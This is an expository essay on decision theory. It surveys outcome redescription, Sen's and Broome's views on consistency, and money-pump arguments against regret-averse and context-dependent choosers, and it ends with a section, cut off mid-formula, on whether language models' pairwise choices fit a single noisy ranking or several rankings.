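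Others have built the forgone option into the formal theory. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Counterfactual Desirability*, extend Jeffrey's theory to cover what would have happened and show that people who care about this can still maximize a measure of desirability, even when they make the Allais choices. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) also accommodates the Allais paradox by letting utility depend on what each available option would have led to. Adding another axiom reduces these utilities to standard ones.

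### If every difference may count

A more serious problem is that unrestricted redescription of outcomes can remove any preference cycle. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) illustrates this with two characters. One is Broome's Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Once cowardice is part of the outcome, his ranking is consistent, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

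Herb wants only a good return on his shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. His preferences hardly seem rational, but counting the forgone option as part of each outcome makes them transitive. "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" goes at the top of his ranking and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" at the bottom.

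The method can remove any cycle, so transitivity no longer rules out any choices, much as a utility function that can vary freely with the menu fits every set of choices. Menu independence becomes empty too, because it applies only to choices from menus that share an option, and no two menus share one if each option's description includes its menu.

This matters most to people who think rationality requires only consistency. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes two kinds of followers of David Hume. Extreme Humeans hold that no preference can be irrational. Moderate Humeans hold that no single preference can be irrational, but some combinations can. If every difference between outcomes may count, the moderate view permits the same preferences as the extreme one.

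Regret theory does not become empty in this way, because it specifies in advance what counts. It still rules out the opposite cycle among the long shot, the likely bet and the sure sum, even with six options instead of three. But transitivity no longer connects the choices, so this prediction now depends entirely on the assumption that large gaps matter disproportionately.

### Broome's restriction

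Broome's 1991 solution is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another version lets outcomes be distinguished as finely as one likes, but requires people to be indifferent between them unless some difference makes a preference rational. Broome regards the two versions as essentially the same condition. If refusing the mountains is cowardly, staying at home is worse when mountaineering is the alternative, and Maurice's preferences are consistent. Herb's Fiat shares bring the same return whichever company he turns down, so his preferences remain cyclic.

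In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses a similar principle to deal with comparisons that no menu can offer. Suppose Maurice also prefers mountaineering to home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome. This completes a cycle, but no possible choice could reveal it. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may plausibly care about cowardice but not about the alternative as such. On that view, home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome is just staying at home without being a coward, and Maurice could face a choice between that and mountaineering, for example if he had just proved his courage in some other way.

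Regret allows a similar reply. If the feeling is what matters to her, an experimenter can vary it without changing the gambles by controlling what she finds out. Bell's 1983 sequel, *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, discusses cases in which people never learn what the rejected option would have produced.

Suppose the regret-averse chooser has taken the likely bet over the long shot, and that hiding the long shot's result would spare her both regret and rejoicing. With the result hidden, the likely bet would be worth 3.17 to her, its expected choiceless utility. If she feels only regret, finding out reduces this to 1.44, so she would pay to have the result hidden. If she rejoices as strongly as she regrets, finding out raises it to 3.33, so she would pay to see the result. Whether she pays to hide the result or to see it could therefore distinguish between the two columns of the table,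 which her choices between gambles cannot do.

One of Filipović's objections to Broome's restriction is that it gives no clear verdict in slightly different cases. Suppose Maurice chooses the mountains because at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to visit them. To decide whether this is a different outcome, we have to know whether it is rational to care about feeling silly because of a rejected option, which is what the restriction was meant to settle. If feeling silly counts, it is also hard to say why Herb's hatred does not.

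The restriction also requires a theory of what people may rationally care about, and we cannot derive one from consistency alone. Such a theory would probably depend on circumstances, since what counts as cowardly varies between cultures. Two people could then have the same preferences for the same reasons, yet only one of them would be rational.

It is also unclear why Maurice should obey the restriction if that means ignoring a feeling of silliness that matters to him. Broome can answer that goodness is transitive as a matter of logic, so anyone whose preferences run in a circle must be wrong about what is better. Filipović doubts that this is a truth of logic and asks why it would govern what people do as well as what they believe.

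Others have tried to keep transitivity from being an empty requirement without appealing to an outside standard. In 1996, James Dreier proposed that people test their preferences in imagination. If Maurice's redescribed ranking is genuine, he must also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering when he imagines that choice. Transitivity would then still rule out some preferences. But Filipović points out that Herb could have all the imagined preferences he needs and his actual choices would look no more sensible.

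Mamou argued in 2020 that there is nothing to redescribe, because decision theory already assumes that each outcome includes everything the agent cares about. What counts as a good description is then a question for another theory. But Herb cares about which shares he turned down, so this assumption doesn't exclude his case either. Filipović sees the underlying difficulty as being that the same interests determine both which outcomes differ and how the agent ranks them, so the ranking will seldom fail.

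Filipović would give up redescription and accept transitivity as a requirement only in some domains. It could apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. This keeps the axiom strong where it applies, but deciding where it applies seems to require much the same judgement about what people may care about.

### Sen's challenge to internal consistency

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) calls the idea that choices can be consistent in themselves "essentially confused". He argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

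In one of his examples, a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat the one that is left. The guest takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when offered both apples, the guest politely takes the small one. These choices form a cycle, although the guest has made no mistake.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a similar example in 1957. A diner orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. This violates menu independence, yet it makes sense if the diner takes the frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. Someone who saw only the orders could not tell this diner from one influenced by a decoy.

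Sen and Broome both think that outside knowledge is necessary. Broome would use it to build politeness into the outcomes, and would then require preferences over those outcomes to be transitive. Sen instead takes the example to show that a cycle among the pieces of fruit is not by itself a fault.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, reply that the standard theory can accommodate norms if it includes them explicitly. Suppose a norm forbids taking the larger of two apples. The guest's choices then fit a single ranking (large apple, orange, small apple), with the guest picking the highest-ranked fruit the norm permits. The theory still rules out some choices, such as a cycle among an orange, a pear and a plum. But an observer has to know the norm before checking whether choices fit the theory, which is much of what Sen claimed.

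A practical objection is that economists often see only what people buy, and want to test whether those choices are consistent without knowing the reasons for them. Laboratory experiments partly meet this need because manners matter less in a private choice between gambles for money than at a host's table, but participants can still feel regret.

The comparison between regret theory and salience theory also supports Sen. Since the 1982 version of regret theory is a special case of salience theory, a regret-averse person and a local thinker can make the same choices. If redescription is legitimate for one but not the other, we cannot tell from their choices alone which is consistent.

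### Regret, attention and decoys

It is reasonable to count felt regret as part of the outcome. Like a headache, it is an experience that follows the draw, and it seems rational to prefer an outcome without it. This is consistent with Bleichrodt and Wakker's view that the regret serves no purpose.

The claim is weaker if she feels nothing, or never learns what she missed, and minds only that she could have done better. Gustafsson considers it irrational to distinguish between having an outcome and having that same outcome when you could have kept a better one. Bradley and Stefánsson, by contrast, let what could have happened affect the value of what does happen. Broome's restriction does not settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over what it is rational to care about.

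A local thinker has a much weaker case for redescribing her outcomes, because she cares only about the value of the money. Winning nothing is equally bad for her whether she turned down £8 or £4.30. Under Broome's restriction the two cases count as the same outcome, so her preferences still form a cycle.

The same applies to the customer who switches from the $10 wine to the $20 wine when the shop adds one for $30. In the salience model, "the $20 wine with a $30 wine beside it" is no better for her than the $20 wine alone. But another customer, who is embarrassed to buy the most expensive wine in the shop, might make the same switch because the $20 wine is no longer the most expensive. Her reason is similar to that of Sen's guest, and the embarrassment she avoids can be part of the outcome.

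## Whether these agents can be money-pumped

Cyclic preferences can cost money, however one describes the outcomes. The regret-averse chooser prefers the sure sum to the likely bet, the long shot to the sure sum, and the likely bet to the long shot. Suppose she owns the likely bet and a trader offers her three swaps before the draw, at a penny each. The table gives her margin for accepting each swap, with C(x) = x^0.8 and Q(d) = d^1.5 as before. Payoffs are net of the pennies she has paid, and C(−x) = −C(x) applies to tickets on which she loses money.

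| She gives up | She gets | Margin for accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | Sure sum, minus 1p | 0.51 |
| Sure sum, minus 1p | Long shot, minus 2p | 1.32 |
| Long shot, minus 2p | Likely bet, minus 3p | 0.48 |

She accepts every offer and ends up with the likely bet again, 3p poorer. The local thinker with δ = 0.6 has the same cycle and also loses 3p.

This pump works if she treats each offer as a fresh choice between two options, ignoring later offers and the options she has given up. Gustafsson calls this myopic choice. Her preferences must also stay the same throughout and be strong enough that she will pay a small amount for each swap. The regret-averse chooser's cycle also requires all three options to pay out on the same ticket. If each had its own draw, she would prefer the long shot to the likely bet by 0.66 and refuse the last swap.

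The trader can't repeat the round indefinitely. Once she has lost about £3.90, the sure sum would leave her only 40p ahead, and she no longer prefers it to the likely bet. The local thinker's cycle also disappears eventually, because contrasts fade as payoffs move away from zero. Either of them would lose everything only by judging each new offer as if she had lost nothing so far.

### Keeping the whole menu in view

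Loomes and Sugden's claim that cyclic preferences need not lead to endless trading or bankruptcy depends on how their theory treats larger menus. An agent who knows that all three options are on offer compares each with the others, which gives each option a single value. Under Quiggin's rule, which compares each payoff with the best one available in the same state, the likely bet ranks first, the long shot second and the sure sum last. As long as she keeps all three in view, she swaps only for a higher-ranked option. She refuses the first swap if she starts with the likely bet, but if she starts with the sure sum, she pays for two swaps and stops at the likely bet. The local thinker, who picks the long shot from the full menu, would accept the first two swaps and refuse the third.

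An agent who follows Quiggin's rule can't be money-pumped if the menu is fixed. The best payoff in each state then stays the same, so she values an option by a probability-weighted sum of utilities that depend only on its payoff and the state. She therefore maximizes expected utility, though with utilities that can vary by state, and no series of offers can make her pay for what she already had.

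But she has to keep the original menu in mind while the real one shrinks. When the trader makes his last offer, the sure sum is gone, and if she drops it from the comparison, she is back to her pairwise preferences. Many philosophers think it is a mistake to compare options with something one can no longer have. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues instead that the pump works only because critics of her preferences have assumed an agent without a memory.

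Also, an agent who avoids bankruptcy can still be exploited. In Gustafsson's view, paying even a penny for what she could have kept for free is enough to show that something is wrong.

In 2013 Gustafsson tried to make the argument without any trades. If someone with cyclic preferences must choose from all three options at once, no choice can satisfy her, because she will prefer another option to whichever one she picks. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replied that this assumes preferences between pairs carry over to the full menu. Preferences that depend on context need not carry over, and under Quiggin's rule the regret-averse chooser is content with the likely bet when all three options are available. Piper, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, also rejects the one-shot version and argues that the argument needs choices spread over time, which keeps foresight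 and planning relevant as defences.

### Looking ahead

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that anyone who realized what the trader was doing would stop dealing with him. A pump that relies on the trader knowing more than his victim proves little, since ignorance can cost a rational person money. So suppose she knows every offer in advance and decides by working backward from what she will choose later.

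At the last offer she would swap the long shot for the likely bet. So if she trades the sure sum for the long shot, she will end up with the likely bet minus 3p, and she would rather keep the sure sum. The first swap therefore leaves her with the sure sum minus a penny. She prefers that to the likely bet, so she makes this one trade and stops. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that this holds for cycles of any length. Since she correctly predicts where a trade will lead, she never makes one that brings her back to the start with less money.

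In 1997, however, Rabinowicz found a pump that catches people who look ahead. The trader still makes three offers but is now persistent, so if she refuses a swap, he repeats it at the next stage. What she ends up with depends only on how many swaps she makes:

| Swaps made | Final result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Likely bet |
| 1 | Sure sum, minus 1p |
| 2 | Long shot, minus 2p |
| 3 | Likely bet, minus 3p |

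At the last stage she accepts whatever he offers, because she prefers each row to the one above it. At the middle stage she knows she will do this, so refusing would mean one fewer swap in total, and she accepts again. At the first stage, accepting leads to three swaps and refusing leads to two. She prefers the likely bet minus 3p to the long shot minus 2p, so she accepts and completes the cycle. The same reasoning works for any number of stages, because if she will accept every later offer, refusing now only leaves her one step further back in the cycle.

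The argument's weak point is that, to work out what would happen if she refused the first offer, she must assume that she would choose rationally afterwards, even though refusing would itself have been irrational. Dougherty makes this objection in *A Deluxe Money Pump* and accuses Rabinowicz of overlooking it. The passage he quotes is about the standard pump, where Rabinowicz is right that the problem does not arise. But the objection does apply to the persistent trader, and Rabinowicz later accepted it.

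### The upfront pump, move by move

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) avoids the difficulty by reversing the order of the offers. The agent starts with the likely bet, and the offers stop once she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1p to end the dealing | Likely bet, minus 1p | The trader offers the long shot |
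| Swap the likely bet for the long shot | Long shot | The trader offers the sure sum |
| Swap the likely bet for the sure sum | Sure sum | Likely bet |

She starts from the bottom row. There she would trade the likely bet for the sure sum, which she prefers by 0.52. Refusing the long shot would therefore get her the sure sum, and since she prefers the long shot by 1.39, she would accept the long shot. The opening offer is therefore a choice between the likely bet minus a penny and the long shot. She prefers the likely bet minus a penny by 0.45, so she pays the penny, and she would have paid up to about 33p. She already owned the likely bet and could have kept it for nothing by refusing three times.

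Paying at the opening offer is the best she can do given how she will choose later, even if it looks foolish. Gustafsson criticizes the preferences that keep her from getting the likely bet for free, not her choice to pay.

This pump works even if she doesn't trust herself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose that refusing both of the first two offers were rational. She would then expect to choose rationally at the last one and take the sure sum. But she prefers the long shot to the sure sum, so refusing the long shot cannot have been rational. Now suppose only that refusing the opening offer were rational. She would then take the long shot, as just shown, but she prefers the likely bet minus a penny to the long shot. Refusing the opening offer is therefore irrational too, so rationality requires her to accept it and pay the penny.

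Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the pump by going round the cycle repeatedly. Each option costs a cent more than the one offered next if it is refused, which is the previous option in the cycle. Someone whose preferences stayed cyclic however much she lost would pay a million dollars at the outset. The regret-averse chooser can lose a few pounds this way but not her savings, because her preferences stop being cyclic once she has lost about £3.90.

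Pumps of this kind now extend beyond cyclic preferences. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) construct one for people who avoid or seek out gambles with unknown odds. It also does not assume that people expect to choose rationally after a mistake.

### A pump without predictions

Dougherty's own pump requires no reasoning about future choices. His example uses ice cream, but the gambles X, Y and Z from the discussion of regret theory work better. Each has equal chances of £18, £8 and nothing, arranged so that a regret-averse person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Suppose her choiceless utility is proportional to money and she owns one of each. Together the three gambles pay £26 in every state.

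The trader offers to swap her Y for another X for a penny, and to swap her Z for another Y and her X for another Z at no charge. Whatever she decides about the other two offers, swapping Y for X changes her total payoff by the difference between X and Y, less a penny. She prefers X, so she accepts. She accepts the other two swaps for the same reason, and the three together turn a certain £26 into a certain £25.99.

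The argument assumes that her decisions do not affect one another and that her preference between two gambles does not depend on what else she owns. For a regret-averse person, the second assumption holds only if choiceless utility, C, is proportional to money. The cycle among the likely bet, the long shot and the sure sum depends on a curved C, so Dougherty's pump cannot exploit it. With a straight C and the same Q, she would rank the long shot first, the likely bet second and the sure sum last.

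### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different defence, which he called resolute choice. A resolute person chooses the result she wants from all the possible ones, adopts a plan that leads to it, and carries the plan out. In the upfront pump, she plans to refuse every offer and keeps the likely bet for free.

Resolute choice avoids the money pump only if the agent has a favourite among all the options, because otherwise she has no result to plan for. Rabinowicz calls a preference cycle benign if some option is still worth choosing from the full set, and vicious if none is. Under Quiggin's rule, the regret-averse chooser's cycle is benign, since she picks the likely bet.

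Her plan requires her to turn down the sure sum at the last offer, although she prefers it to the likely bet. Gustafsson asks how she can do this. Perhaps she acts against her preference, but if that preference already reflects everything she cares about, refusing is irrational. Or perhaps adopting the plan changed her preference, in which case she escapes the pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, as the argument was meant to show she should.

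A plan might instead make her unable to accept later offers. Gustafsson replies that binding herself in this way is an extra option that the original problem did not include, and that attaching a high enough cost to it can make it unattractive. Rabinowicz denies that having a plan adds to her options. A resolute agent, he writes, "is not a robot", and she could still decide differently each time she refuses an offer.

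Finally, she may have come to care about sticking to her plan. Gustafsson finds this hard to justify, because by the last offer she has no reason to value the plan apart from having adopted it. This is his best objection to resoluteness as a general defence, but it is less convincing against someone who will regret breaking the plan. If the regret is real, it is part of the outcome, and the trader then has to find a cycle in her preferences among outcomes that include it.

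The philosopher Arif Ahmed's self-regulation, which resembles an idea of Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, is less demanding. An agent who follows it avoids, where possible, any move that might lead to an outcome she would not choose from all those available. Nobody would choose the likely bet minus a penny when the likely bet is available for free, so she refuses the first offer in the upfront pump.

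Gustafsson describes a money pump that works on her too. A die roll gives her the likely bet, the long shot or the sure sum, with equal chances. Before the roll, she can pay a penny to rule out any later trade. Otherwise the trader waits for the result and then offers, for 2p, whichever option she prefers to the one she got. She knows that she will accept, which would leave her with equal chances of the same three options but 2p poorer, so it seems better to pay the penny now. Self-regulation does not help, because she can expect to end up worse off than with the free roll whether or not she pays the penny.

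This argument does not hold for the regret-averse chooser, because she compares the two arrangements roll by roll rather than by their overall odds. However the die lands, the swap gives her something she prefers, so she likes the arrangement with swaps better than the free roll, by 0.79 before the fee. She therefore declines to pay the penny and willingly pays 2p later for the same odds she could have had for nothing. Gustafsson's pump assumes that she dislikes paying more for equal chances, but her preferences already violate that principle.

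### Does exploitability prove irrationality?

Rabinowicz thinks it does not. He imagines a couple who share their assets. The wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader gets the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x, charging each time. The couple end up where they started with less money, although neither has cyclic preferences. They could have avoided the loss by coordinating, but failing to coordinate does not make either of them irrational. A single person choosing at different times may be in a similar position, able to control what she does now but not what she will do later.

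The comparison is limited, as Rabinowicz partly acknowledges, because the husband and wife want different things, while the regret-averse chooser wants the same things at every offer. She therefore hasn't failed to anticipate someone else's wishes. Gustafsson makes this point against a similar comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people with conflicting aims both do worse than they could have done together.

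His own case against cycles rests on six assumptions:

1. She uses foresight wherever she can get without choosing irrationally.
2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
3. Anyone who prefers A to B would still prefer A at some small cost.
4. What is rational at any point depends only on what she can still reach.
5. If certain preferences would force her to choose irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
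6. The upfront pump is possible.

Given the fifth assumption, it doesn't matter that few people ever meet such a trader. The fourth, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is the one a defender of regret theory should contest, since someone who keeps considering the whole menu lets unavailable options influence her. Gustafsson regards that as a version of the sunk-cost fallacy. This seems right for the local thinker, who wants only money, but it is less clear for someone who will feel worse if she remembers what she gave up.

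These assumptions rule out cycles, but transitivity requires more than that. The regret-averse chooser also violates it without a cycle, since she prefers X to Y but finds both exactly as good as W, which pays £0, £8 and £18 in the three states. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, describes how Gustafsson turned such cases into cycles in 2010. Let a die decide which gamble she gets:

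| | Die shows 1–2 | Die shows 3–4 | Die shows 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package 1 | X | W | Y |
| Package 2 | W | Y | X |
| Package 3 | Y | X | W |

Package 2 is as good as package 1 on the first four numbers and better on the last two, so she prefers it. In the same way, she prefers package 3 to package 2 and package 1 to package 3. A trader can use these packages to money-pump her.

Mongin objects that preferences may depend on the event that settles the gamble. His example is a climber who cares which of three mountains he climbs only if he is moderately fit. All three bore him when he is very fit and are equally horrible when he is unfit. If his fitness decides which one he climbs, only one of the three comparisons is strict, and no cycle forms. The objection limits the argument but does not protect the regret-averse chooser, because her C and Q are the same whatever the die shows, and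 each package beats the one before it by 1.04.

### Invulnerable without being consistent

Cubitt and Sugden proved in 2001 that avoiding money pumps does not require the standard axioms. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a second requirement, maximal opportunism, under which an agent must take every advantage on offer. They needed the second requirement because someone who refuses all trades can never lose money. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements and satisfy none of the standard consistency conditions.

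A simple rule lets a person avoid being money-pumped even if her preferences depend on context. Before dealing with a trader, she lists every result his offers could lead to. She crosses out any result that pays less in every state than another on the list, picks one of the rest by whatever method she likes, and makes the choices that lead to it. She then never pays for something she could have had for free, and never passes up free money. Her method can still produce cycles in her choices from pairs, let a third option reverse her choice between two others, and let a change in a payoff that two options share alter her choice between them.

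Foresight alone does not guarantee maximal opportunism. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a problem in which looking ahead is self-defeating even without the disputed assumption about trust after a mistake. In a version with the three options, she can first take the likely bet. If she declines, she can take the long shot, and if she declines that too, she can choose between the sure sum and the likely bet plus a penny. She would take the sure sum at the end, so she would take the long shot before that, and so she takes the likely bet at the start. Nobody has exploited her, but she ends up with the likely bet when she could have had the same bet plus a penny.

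Cubitt and Sugden present two further conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, imply that a single ordering explains the agent's choices and that those choices satisfy the sure-thing principle. At least one of these conditions must require more than protection against pumps, because if both followed from invulnerability and opportunism, the erratic picker could not exist.

The regret-averse chooser already satisfies the sure-thing principle in pairwise choices, so the two conditions would only stop her from ranking options differently on different menus. She can be as opportunist as anyone, but because no single ordering explains her choices, she has to reject at least one of the conditions. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the menu matters to her. If she will feel the loss of a particular forgone payoff, ranking options without regard to the menu would mean ignoring something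 she cares about. The local thinker can't give this reason, because the menu affects her choices only by distorting the weights she gives to payoffs. She would be better off if she accepted both conditions.

In a parallel theorem about planning in decision trees, the economist Peter Hammond shows that preferences are what he calls prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. Together with Cubitt and Sugden's result, this suggests that the axioms come from requirements on how plans must fit together, which go beyond avoiding sure losses.

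### Cycles that the classic pump does not reach

A cycle of choices is sometimes correct. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, cite an example from Colin Blyth in which runner A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Someone betting on two-runner races should back A against B, B against C, and C against A.

A trader cannot money-pump this gambler. If he has backed A against B, he will not pay to switch to C, because C is not in the race. Suppose that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time. He might pay to have C replace B and to move his bet to C, which raises his chance of winning from 55% to 65%. He then has no reason to pay for another change, because the three races have a transitive order by his chance of winning, even though the runners form a cycle.

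Bar-Hillel and Margalit think the same defence works for regret. In one of their examples, a person gains $800 on shares she bought the day before, $900 on shares she has not touched for months, or $1,000 on shares after just selling half of them. She may prefer the $800 to the $900 because she can congratulate herself on the purchase, and the $900 to the $1,000 because the sale would annoy her. She may still prefer the $1,000 to the $800 because the extra $200 outweighs the annoyance.

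The comparison with the gambler works only if the regret-averse chooser can turn down an offer without being affected by it. The gambler can refuse a new race and keep his old one. But if a person feels regret over any option she could have had, each new offer changes what her present option is worth to her. Suppose the chooser feels regret but no rejoicing. After taking the sure sum over the likely bet, she values her position at 2.67. Once the trader offers her the long shot, keeping the sure sum is worth only −0.14 to her, because she would be passing up the long shot. Taking the long shot is worth 1.25, so she takes it, though she would have preferred not to receive the offer. The trader can exploit her because she cannot refuse the offer and keep her old comparison.

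Even where the money pump fails, these agents face other disadvantages. Whoever groups a person's options can still steer her choice, just as whoever sets the order of the races can favour a runner. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people who learn to be less swayed by regret may be better off materially, which is close to Bleichrodt and Wakker's advice.

### Decoys and spinners

When the weights depend on the menu, a trader can money-pump an agent without a cycle in her pairwise choices. The customer in the salience model for goods buys the $10 wine when the only alternative costs $20, but buys the $20 wine when a $30 one is also available. A shop can display the $30 bottle, charge her a small fee to exchange the $10 wine for the $20 one, then remove the $30 bottle and charge her again to switch back. She would pay both times because she values the wines very differently in the two situations.

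A comment on the forum post *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* describes a version of the pump in which the trader must keep all earlier offers open. The $30 bottle would then stay on the shelf, and the customer would have no reason to change back. In this setting, people can have different utility functions for different menus, as long as menus with the same best achievable outcome have the same function.

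Relative thinking can also produce an ordinary cycle. The person who chose an option with utilities of 4.1 and 0 over one with utilities of 2 and 2 priced the first at 4.10 and the second at 4.52. She therefore prefers the first option to the second, the second to 4.30 in money, and 4.30 to the first. The upfront pump works on her if she judges each offer only by the two results it can lead to. If she works out the ranges from everything the trader could leave her with, her weights stay fixed and the pump fails.

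Randomizing does not protect someone who receives offers in pairs, because the unbeaten mixture of the likely bet, the long shot and the sure sum requires all three to be available. If she is offered only the likely bet and the sure sum, she always picks the sure sum, and the pump starts. Someone whose choices are noisy can also be pumped, but more slowly. If she follows her cyclic preferences 80% of the time at each offer, she accepts all three trades in the first round 51% of the time.

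In the table, "proved" means that the result follows from the model and the stated assumptions about how the person chooses. "Argued" means that the claim also depends on a disputed view of what the person could or should do.

| Model | No foresight | Foresight | Resoluteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Exploitable if the options share a draw (proved) | Exploitable by the upfront pump if only reachable options count; safe under Quiggin's rule if she keeps the menu fixed (both proved) | Safe if she has a favourite and keeps to her plan (proved); keeping to it is rational (argued) |
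| Salience, smooth version | Exploitable (proved) | Exploitable by the upfront pump if she compares options in pairs (proved) | Safe on the same terms (proved); keeping to the plan is rational (argued) |
| Menu-set weights | Exploitable by adding and removing a decoy (proved for the wine example) | Exploitable where pairwise preferences cycle, as relative thinking allows (proved) | Safe if her weights come from one fixed menu (proved); using that menu throughout is rational (argued) |
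| Randomized choice | Exploitable when offers come in pairs (proved) | Exploitable by the upfront pump (proved) | Safe if she spins once and accepts the result (proved); she has reason to accept it (argued) |

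## How language models' choices fit these models

Language models also make choices that form cycles, change with the wording of a question and depend on which other options are offered. There are three main explanations. A language model may have a single ranking of the options and make random errors. Its choices may depend on context in a regular way, as the local thinker's do. Or it may have several rankings and switch between them from one answer to the next. In this research, "the model prefers A to B" means only that it picks A more often than B.

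Each explanation fits part of the evidence. A single preference ranking with random noise describes language models' choices between simple investments well. Several rankings often fit choices in moral dilemmas better, at least in small models. Context has large, partly predictable effects, which have not reliably shrunk as models have grown or spent longer reasoning. The main studies all predate the strongest public models of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are only indirect evidence about those two models.

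### A single ranking with noise

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for a single ranking in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked models which of two possible states of the world they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the utility of an option varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability of choosing A over B is

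P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% when the two averages are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The averages form a single ranking, and the model treats everything else as noise.

Mazeika and colleagues found that this formula fitted the choices of larger models better, and that cycles became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% for the largest. They concluded that coherent preferences emerge with scale. However, the models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now generations behind the leading models.

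*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) also found few cycles. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios with stated expected returns and standard deviations, answering with a single letter. Seven were open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all at least a generation old by late 2026. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C more than 95% of the time, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which did so 86% of the time.

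These figures average over the order of the options, which can strongly affect the choice. Buchanan and Foster showed the seven open models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened 14% of the time when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios had about the same estimated utility.

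Position therefore works mainly as a tie-breaker, which is compatible with a single ranking. But some models treat quite different options as near ties. Judging by each model's response to expected return, being listed first was worth about 3 to 4.5 percentage points of return for Llama 3.1 8B, while being listed second was worth only about 0.4 points for Gemma 4 31B. A trader who controls the order could exploit a large bias by always putting a slightly worse portfolio in the favoured position, even if the averaged preferences contained no cycle.

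### A test that rejects a single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, criticize treating all inconsistency as noise and name Mazeika and colleagues' work as the most direct example. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. All are much smaller and weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

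The language models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the US city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. Chawla and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, with four wordings and randomly chosen labels.

Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C, each at least half the time. To meet the condition, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices, so if the rates are 80% and 70%, the rate for A over C must be at least 80%. Any single ranking with the same noise for every option satisfies this condition, because A's lead over C is at least as large as A's lead over B and B's lead over C, and a larger lead cannot make errors more common.

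Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of this requirement, averaged over all triples. They compared this shortfall with the shortfall in choices simulated from a single ranking, without assuming any particular shape for the noise. The observed shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case. The difference was still significant for all models and tasks when the comparison was limited to one wording and one order.

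Violations of strong stochastic transitivity do not quite refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, which lets some options be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 2. The model then predicts that A is chosen over B 88% of the time and B over C 60%, but A over C only 69%. These predictions violate strong stochastic transitivity even though the average utilities give a single ranking.

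However, unequal noise cannot make a model's more frequent choices in each pair form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle from GPT-OSS 20B, which tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. One example is weak evidence, since 50 items form 19,600 triples and a few will form cycles through sampling error alone.

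### Several rankings at once

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several rankings. Their model picks ranking k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then tosses a fair coin, which allows for models that choose at random when a question is difficult. Otherwise it applies the Bradley–Terry formula to that ranking's scores, θₖ. The probability of choosing A over B under ranking k is therefore

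αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(θₖ(B) − θₖ(A))).

The effective number of rankings depends on how evenly the probabilities are spread:

N = exp(−(π₁ ln π₁ + π₂ ln π₂ + …)).

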